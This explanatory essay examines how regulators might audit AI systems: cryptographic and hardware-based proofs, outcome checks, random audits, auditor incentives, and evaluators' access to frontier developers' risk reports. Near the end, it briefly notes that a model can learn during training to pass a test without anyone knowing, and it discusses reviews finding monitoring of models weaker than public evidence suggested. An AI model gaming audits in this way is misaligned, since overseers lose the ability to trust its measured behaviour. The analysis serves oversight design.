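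Other systems are getting faster. The review *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) puts an earlier system at close to 15 minutes for a single pass through a 13-billion-parameter model, but it also lists a vendor that reports 53 tokens a second for a 31-billion-parameter model. The method in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) produces a proof in milliseconds for a 7-billion-parameter model, where an older method needed 388 seconds. The newer method is faster because it gives up some cryptographic certainty and instead assumes that different models leave distinguishable internal traces.

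Proofs may be most practical for the smaller models that many lenders and employers use. *FairZK* (2025) describes a system that proved the fairness of a model with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds. The system used the model's parameters and summary information about the inputs, without running the model on a test set.

A valid cryptographic proof can still certify a bad model. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) showed that a firm that knew the test data in advance could get a certificate of more than 99% accuracy for a model that was less than 30% accurate on fresh data of the same kind. The cryptography worked, but the test didn't measure how the model would behave afterwards. Six of the nine published schemes examined in the paper were at least partly vulnerable. The paper recommends test data that is independent of both the model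 and its training data, so an auditor can't safely use public benchmarks or reuse questions the firm has seen.

A certificate also doesn't show that customers get the certified model. To show that, the firm would have to attach a proof to every answer it gives them, or at least to a random sample of answers chosen afterward. And a proof about a model can't establish whether a bank has a written complaints procedure.

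### Sealed hardware

Secure hardware can do a similar job much faster. Some chips can run a program in a sealed area that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The chip then signs an attestation, a statement of exactly which software it loaded. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that on recent Nvidia chips this protection covers the model, the users' questions and the answers.

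*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents an early prototype. The auditor loads its secret questions into a sealed area of the hardware and the firm loads its secret model, so neither sees the other's. The hardware runs the test and publishes a signed result tied to that model and that set of questions. Customers can later check that the model answering them is the one that passed.

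The prototype ran on ordinary processors. It was about 100 times slower than a graphics chip and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12. Schnabl and colleagues expected the overhead to fall to about five times with secure graphics chips, which are now available. *Attestable Audit* (2026) sets out a design that uses these chips to test proprietary models for weaknesses such as vulnerability to hidden instructions. Microsoft already sells a service that runs language models in sealed hardware under a public policy listing the approved models and instructions, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026). Listing the instructions is important because a firm can greatly change a chatbot's behaviour without changing the model.

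Everyone has to trust the chip's maker, and the chip's protection can be broken. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed *TEE.fail*, an attack on the secure hardware of Intel and AMD. SecurityWeek reports that it can also extract keys that let an attacker run AI workloads without Nvidia's protections while appearing to have them. The attacker needs physical access to the machine, and Intel (2025) treats physical attacks of this kind as outside the scope of its protection.

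That may be a reasonable position for cloud computing, where customers mainly worry about remote attackers and dishonest staff. In an audit, however, the most likely attacker is the firm being audited, which may own the machine. A regulator that relies on attestations should therefore require the firm to run the test in a data centre that someone else controls.

### Evidence the firm never handles

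Even a perfect test of the right model measures only how it behaves in the test. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that users and outside researchers often see behaviour that doesn't appear in controlled conditions. Outcome measures use evidence from outside the test. Researchers discovered Volkswagen's cheating by driving the cars on ordinary roads. In He's simulation of machine-readable rules, checking for signs of harm provided most of the benefit.

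A regulator could compare an audit's results with an outcome measure. If a bank's chatbot explains the complaints procedure in 98% of the auditor's conversations, the regulator could ask 400 randomly chosen customers who had complained whether the chatbot had explained it to them. If only 70% said yes, the difference would be far too large to be chance. Some customers will have forgotten or misunderstood, so the gap wouldn't prove gaming, but it would be a strong reason to send an examiner. The regulator would have to draw the names itself from the full list of complaints, because the bank could otherwise pick its most satisfied customers.

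Measuring outcomes is slower than testing, and detecting harms that victims can't see, such as biased hiring, requires collecting data on many people. *Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues, 2024) argues that researchers, journalists and campaign groups should do some of this work, since they have no contract with the firm. It points out that the EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers access to platforms' data, while the AI Act has no equivalent for high-risk systems. One of the paper's examples of harm is Rotterdam's welfare-fraud software, which was biased against immigrants.

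Whistleblowers can provide evidence of intent, which no test can. The public knows why Meta deleted scam ads in Japan only because journalists obtained internal documents. Large numbers of tips can also roughly indicate where evasion is most common, and researchers have used them this way in Italy. But whistleblowers reveal an unknown share of gaming, and some tips are mistaken or malicious. AI may also reduce the number of potential whistleblowers. A scheme that once needed a dozen employees might need one person with a rehearsal tool, and there may be no one who knows about the gaming if a model learns it during training.

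Random in-depth audits don't depend on anyone coming forward. Tax authorities usually select from all taxpayers, but a regulator that wants to detect gaming can learn more by selecting from deployments that passed the screen. In the example with 10,000 deployments, only 20 of the 9,330 that passed in the first year were in breach, so 500 random audits of that group would find about one breach.

| What firms do after the first year | Breaches among deployments that pass | Expected in 500 random examinations |
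|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 20 | 1 |
| Half of the 180 flagged breaches end because firms comply | 20 | 1 |
| Firms disguise half of the 180 from the screen | 110 | 6 |

Examiners would find four or more breaches only about 2% of the time if firms had complied, and about 83% of the time if firms had disguised their breaches. This design separates the two explanations much better than a sample of all deployments, where the expected numbers of breaches were 5.5 and 10. It still takes up most of the thirty examiners' year, and it works only if they can detect the disguised breaches.

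### What a field test would look like

Almost all the support for these designs comes from theorems, simulations and laboratory prototypes. Nobody has yet tested them on firms with real money at stake and an AI auditor they could try to fool.

| Design | Best evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Hidden questions | Theorems, and simulated cheating on three public datasets |
| Hidden dates | A simulation, and a field experiment on fish inspections |
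| Minimum sample | A simulation |
| Worst-version scoring | Theorems and simulations |
| Access to internals | Laboratory tests on small classifiers and four language models |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Theorems and working prototypes |
| Secure hardware | Working prototypes and commercial services |
| Outcome measures | Field use in other industries |

The theorems hold under their assumptions, but a regulator can't use them to predict how often firms would cheat, how much they would spend on it, or whether they would find a workaround the researchers hadn't considered.

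A regulator could find out with a randomised trial, much like the one in Chile. Suppose it oversees 300 customer-service chatbots. It announces the test dates and reuses its questions for half of them, chosen at random, and keeps the dates private and writes new questions each time for the rest. Mystery shoppers who don't know which chatbots are in which group then contact all 300 as ordinary customers.

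The trial would compare the two designs by the shoppers' results, because the chatbots with announced tests might well pass more audits while treating customers worse. If 30% of those chatbots failed the shoppers' tests, compared with 15% of the others, a trial of this size would have nearly a 90% chance of detecting the difference. It would need to run for several rounds, because firms take time to learn how to pass. Firms that share a supplier should be in the same group, so that what one learns doesn't reach the other group. Grouping them this way would make the trial less precise unless the regulator could include more suppliers.

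Some questions don't require a full trial. Burnat and Davidson suggest reanalysing a published audit to see how often real classifiers miss every version of a harmful item and how often people disagree about the groups. A regulator could give teams of engineers a chatbot with a known fault and pay them if it passes an audit with the fault still there. The time and money they needed under each audit design would estimate G, the cost of a disguise, which helped determine whether a firm would cheat or comply in the earlier examples.

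## Does automation remove the shortage of auditors, or move it?

AI can greatly reduce the time examiners spend gathering evidence, but the shortage then moves to the people who decide cases and defend those decisions in court, and to access that only the law or the firm can grant. Most audit designs that are harder to game also still need people, such as examiners to carry out random audits and officials who can order a firm to hand over its logs.

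### The optimistic case

O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) argue in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* that AI may make rules about AI much cheaper to follow, though the two generally take opposite sides on how strictly governments should regulate AI. They start from the cost of regulation. California, for example, estimated the initial cost of complying with its consumer privacy law at about $55 billion. Legislators have tried to limit such costs by applying the strictest AI rules only to developers that use enormous amounts of computing power. This spares small firms but doesn't make compliance cheaper for the firms that the rules cover.

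O'Keefe and Frazier expect AI agents to take over much of the work. An agent could test another model for dangerous abilities, watch for security incidents, file transparency reports, track changes in the law and answer a regulator's questions. It couldn't guard a data centre or shorten a compulsory six-month wait before a release, and some safety tests need human participants.

A legislature that passes an expensive rule today, hoping that AI will soon make compliance cheap, may be wrong. O'Keefe and Frazier therefore propose an "automatability trigger", a clause that delays a rule until software can do most of the compliance work. Their example, in which all the figures are placeholders, is a law against the unauthorised export of AI models that cost more than $10 million to train and make it much easier for an untrained person to engineer a pathogen. The law would take effect a month after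 the US Secretary of Commerce determined that a tool could identify the models the law covered, with false-positive and false-negative rates of no more than 1% each. The tool would also have to cost no more than $10,000 per model, be available to every firm on fair terms, and produce a summary that a person could review.

The trigger would cap the cost of compliance for every firm. Software companies would also know that they would have customers if they built the tool. A firm that used an approved tool properly might receive fewer inspections, or a court might presume that it had complied unless the regulator proved otherwise.

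O'Keefe and Frazier think all this works best if regulators automate too. A regulator's software could answer a firm's request for guidance almost immediately, or sort through thousands of comments on a proposed rule. If only the firms automate, the regulator will receive more and longer documents with no more people to read them. American banks already file 4.8 million suspicious-activity reports a year, and investigators seem to use few of them.

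The earlier comparison of compliance and disguise supports the optimists, since cheaper compliance leads more firms to obey even if the auditor gets no better at catching those that don't. But this depends on which costs fall. O'Keefe and Frazier distinguish administrative costs, such as paperwork, from substantive ones, such as redesigning a product. An AI agent can write a bank's complaints procedure in a minute, but the bank still has to pay people to handle the complaints. If AI cuts only the cost of paperwork, it helps a bank that ignores its procedure about as much as one that follows it.

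### Waiting for a tool that works

The trigger in the pathogen example might never go off. To show that a tool misses no more than 1% of dangerous models, somebody has to test it on models already known to be dangerous. A tool that missed 1% would catch all n models in such a test with probability 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% only when n reaches 299. There aren't 299 models known to help untrained people make pathogens, and building them for the test would be reckless. Testing on harmless stand-ins would show only how well the tool recognises stand-ins.

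The same test is feasible for hiring software, since engineers can safely build 300 biased models and count how many the tool catches. The trigger therefore works much better for common harms that people can reproduce in a laboratory than for the catastrophic ones that worry many supporters of AI regulation.

O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that a rule triggered by the availability of tools to check for dangerous abilities could take effect too late if those abilities appear first. They leave legislators to weigh this risk against the harm of regulating too soon. A legislature could limit the delay by setting a date on which the rule takes effect even if no tool is ready.

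### Following one flag to its end

Suppose an AI auditor flags a bank's lending model because it seems to refuse women more often than men with similar finances. An examiner first has to confirm the flag. AI can resubmit the applications, read the bank's logs and assemble a file within hours, but if the bank withholds some of the logs, the examiner will need a legal order to get them.

The bank then sees the evidence and can reply. It might say that the women in the sample had asked for larger loans. Software can test this explanation quickly, but the bank needs a few weeks to prepare its answer. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving audited companies a structured opportunity to correct factual errors, with safeguards to stop them from influencing the conclusions.

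An official then decides whether the bank broke the rule. If the bank appeals, the regulator's lawyers have to defend the decision, and somebody may have to explain to a judge how the AI auditor works. If the decision stands, the bank has to correct its model. AI is especially useful at this stage because the AI auditor can repeat the test every week to see whether the correction lasts.

The table applies these steps to the regulator with 10,000 deployments, whose screen produced 670 flags, 180 of them for real breaches. It assumes that one in five firms in breach appeals. The hours are invented, except for the 80 that match the two-week examination in the original example.

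| Step | Cases a year | Hours per case, people alone | Hours per case, people with AI | What AI cannot supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm the flag | 670 | 80 | 20 | Power to demand records |
| Hear the firm | 180 | 20 | 15 | Time for the firm to reply |
| Decide | 180 | 20 | 20 | Authority to find a breach |
| Defend an appeal | 36 | 300 | 250 | Lawyers, witnesses and a judge |
| Check the remedy | 180 | 20 | 5 | Power to order a correction |
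| Total hours | | 75,200 | 29,600 | |

The thirty examiners have about 55,200 working hours a year. Without AI, they would spend nearly all of them confirming flags and have almost no time left for the 180 firms they caught. With AI, they could finish both jobs in a little over half the year.

However, more than half of the remaining hours go to hearing firms, deciding cases and defending appeals, up from about a quarter. Even if AI confirmed every flag instantly, these other steps would still take 16,200 hours, so the thirty examiners could handle at most about 3.4 times as many cases unless those steps also became faster. Computer engineers call this kind of limit Amdahl's law.

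Firms could also use up much of the saving by appealing more often. If AI makes appeals cheap to write and 60% of the firms in breach appeal instead of 20%, the total rises from 29,600 hours to 47,600. If the regulator then used its AI auditor to check a second rule and got the same number of flags, it would need 95,200 hours. Spare examiners may not help much, because the regulator would mostly be short of lawyers.

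A regulator that can't carry out these later steps gains little from better screening. The IRS may face this problem after losing so many examiners. New York City would face it too if software searched thousands of employers' websites for missing bias audits, because officials would still have to investigate how each employer used its hiring tools.

Auditing the largest AI developers takes much more work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the study took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks, including about fifteen staff interviews. That is about 27 weeks of one person's work, or nearly 14 of the two-week examinations in the example, to study one question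 at one company.

Repeating the exercise at all six companies in the White House Accord would keep three or four people busy for a year. Any large government could afford to do that and to ask many more questions. It would have more trouble finding people with the right expertise and getting the companies to let them in.

### Who should choose and pay the auditor?

Illinois will require large AI developers to hire their own auditors, and the companies in the Accord have agreed to do the same. The Indian state of Gujarat had a similar system for factory pollution, in which each plant chose and paid the private firm that audited it. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues) reports a two-year field experiment that tested an alternative.

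Plants in the control group kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For the other plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent agencies checked a random sample of these auditors' reports, and in the second year the auditors also received a bonus for accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was typically higher. The same bunching appeared in Italian tax returns, but here the auditors produced it. Under the new system, they reported more truthfully and falsely certified far fewer plants as compliant. The plants also cut their pollution, which matters most because more honest reports would have done little for people living nearby if the plants had carried on as before.

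The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and back-checks together, so it is unclear how much each contributed. Combining them makes sense, though, because back-checks can deter false passes with smaller penalties when auditors don't lose business by failing clients. Suppose a software auditor expects to lose $60,000 in future business if it fails a client. If a back-check would expose a false pass 10% of the time, the penalty for a false pass has to exceed $600,000 to make honesty more profitable. If a central body assigns clients regardless of past results, the auditor loses nothing by failing one, so a much smaller penalty is enough, unless the client offers a bribe.

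The company that sells an AI auditor has an incentive to keep clients happy, even though the software itself does not. Firms that choose their own auditing software will tend to buy the product that gives them the fewest problems. Without intending to deceive anyone, a vendor may notice that customers complain about false positives but never about missed breaches, and make the software less sensitive for every customer.

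An AI regulator could copy the Gujarat system by collecting fees from all firms and randomly assigning each one an auditing tool from an approved list. It would pay every vendor a fixed fee per audit, whatever the tool found. Human examiners would repeat a random sample of the audits, including some that found nothing, and vendors would earn a bonus if the examiners' results matched theirs. The bonus would have to depend on missed breaches as well as false positives, or vendors would have a reason to tune their tools towards one kind of mistake.

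The regulator would also have to control the tool's settings and ban vendors from selling audited firms software that helps them pass. Even then, random assignment would achieve less than in Gujarat if all the approved tools ran on the same model, because a firm could practice against that model without knowing which vendor it would get. Owning the software wouldn't make the regulator completely impartial either, since an office with a long backlog has reason to prefer a tool that flags less.

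For audits of the leading developers, Brundage and colleagues recommend public disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before people move between auditing and industry, and standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. They also want governments to create an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American board that inspects accounting firms. They describe the search for other ways to pay auditors as urgent.

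According to Bot Mutiny, METR took no payment from Anthropic for its study, though it used the company's models for free, mostly to analyse data. This removes most of the problem of a company paying its own evaluators, but Anthropic still decides which evaluators to invite. The company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists expertise and independence among the things evaluators need.

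### What the auditor gets to see

Brundage and colleagues recommend the lowest of their four assurance levels as a starting point for frontier AI in general, and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At the second level, auditors see more private information, rely less on the company's statements, and examine the whole company as well as particular systems. Brundage and colleagues call for research and pilot projects to make the top two levels feasible.

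An AI auditor can run far more tests without moving an audit up a level. If the company selects the documents, it still controls what the auditor sees, even if the auditor reads a million of them. To reach the second level, the auditor needs access to records that the company might not have chosen to show.

METR's review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows how much the choice of documents can matter. Anthropic had concluded that there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning AI systems acting on goals their developers did not intend. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) agrees that this was probably right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It calls the evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

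The reviewers had read the internal version of the report, which included examples that Anthropic left out of the public one. Those examples led them to think the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. However carefully it read, an AI auditor given only the public report would probably have judged the monitoring too favourably.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They relied entirely on the internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact what they wrote. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers made only minor changes in response to its comments.

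Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also contains a review by one of the company's own Claude models, a real case of AI auditing a firm's account of its AI. The review took 24 minutes, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. It first disclosed a conflict of interest, since a Claude model was assessing claims about Claude models. It called Anthropic's assessment candid overall but described part of it as "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also objected that Anthropic had redacted one of the most informative incidents about how well its models were aligned. Anthropic accepted the criticisms as fair.

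The review is encouraging because an AI system with access to private information produced useful criticism very quickly, and the company published it. But the company also supplied the model, the documents and the permission to publish. A reader can't tell from three good criticisms how many other problems the model missed, and a model from the same family may share the weaknesses of the models under review.

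The public and private versions also differed on how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. The public version put the speedup at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. Both versions are defensible, but the public one would leave a reader more confident that the speedup was below two.

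Anthropic has since given its evaluators more access, on clearly better terms than those of the earlier review. In October 2026, it began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal tools as its own risk team has, and it cannot veto publication of their risk analysis (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*).

The public still can't check much of the evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could freely state its main conclusions and disclose that it had relied on redacted material, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust. A regulator with a legal right to the full report could check the evidence, and Brundage and colleagues suggest that some regulators should receive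 unredacted reports.

Auditors need access, but they also need to know what would count as proof. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "auditing" AI companies is premature, because the companies don't make standardised claims about the risk of losing control of AI that anyone could clearly verify or refute. The field also has no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. Auditors can test the claim that a chatbot explains the complaints procedure in 98% of conversations, but faster software won't let them test the claim that catastrophe is unlikely in the same way.

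### A public standard and a private test

Auditors need to be unpredictable, but firms need to know what the law requires. A regulator can usually satisfy both needs by publishing the standard and keeping the test private. For example, it could publish a rule that a lender must approve equally qualified men and women at rates within five percentage points of each other, without revealing which 400 applications the auditor will send, which accounts it will use or when it will send them. The lender can follow the rule without these details, which would only help it prepare for the test.

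The regulator can also keep secret the score it uses to choose which lenders to visit, as the IRS does with taxpayers. American freedom-of-information law lets agencies withhold investigation guidelines if publishing them could help people get around the law. Being flagged inconveniences an innocent firm but doesn't punish it.

Courts don't always accept secret screening. In 2020, a court in The Hague struck down the law behind SyRI, a Dutch system that combined official records to identify people who might be committing welfare or tax fraud. The government had refused to reveal the risk model, partly because people might change their behaviour to avoid it. The court found that the system was not transparent enough for anyone to check it properly. It based its decision on individuals' right to privacy, so a sole trader might have a strong claim against similar screening, though a bank's would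 be weaker.

Secrecy is hardest to justify when a score directly determines what a firm must do. The Federal Reserve's stress test sets banks' capital requirements, and the Fed agreed to publish its models after the banks sued. If an AI regulator allowed a product on the market only when the regulator's AI auditor scored it above 0.7, the scoring method would effectively be law, and firms could reasonably demand to see it.

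Once the regulator accuses a lender of discrimination, it has to show the lender the evidence, so the lender can point out mistakes such as the auditor misreading an answer or comparing a man with no debts to a woman with several. The regulator can keep the 400 applications private until then, hand them over with the lender's answers, and never use them again. Writing a new set might take human examiners weeks, but an AI auditor can do it in minutes, so automation makes it easier for the regulator to give the lender a fair hearing.

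Advisers could still collect the old tests. If the regulator disclosed 400 questions in each of 180 cases a year, it would release 72,000 questions annually, which might be plenty to train a good imitation of its auditor. A court could limit this disclosure by showing the questions only to the firm's lawyers and an independent expert, under a duty of confidentiality, but small firms would find it harder to pay for the lawyers and the expert.

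The regulator also has to be able to reproduce a finding to defend it on appeal. A vendor may withdraw the auditor's model before the case reaches court, so the regulator should keep the test inputs, the firm's answers and the auditor's instructions. It should also base its finding on evidence that a person can check, such as the difference in approval rates. LLM judges can give the right verdict for a false reason, and a bank's lawyers would quickly find the error.

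O'Keefe and Frazier suggest lighter treatment for firms that use approved tools, which could make appeals harder for the regulator. If a court presumes that such a firm has complied, the regulator has to prove that it hasn't. They would withdraw the protection from a firm that gave the tool misleading information or knowingly manipulated it. But a model can learn during training to pass a test without anyone at the firm knowing. The presumption would be safer if it also lapsed whenever evidence from customers contradicted the tool's verdict, so that the regulator didn't have to prove that anyone meant to cheat.
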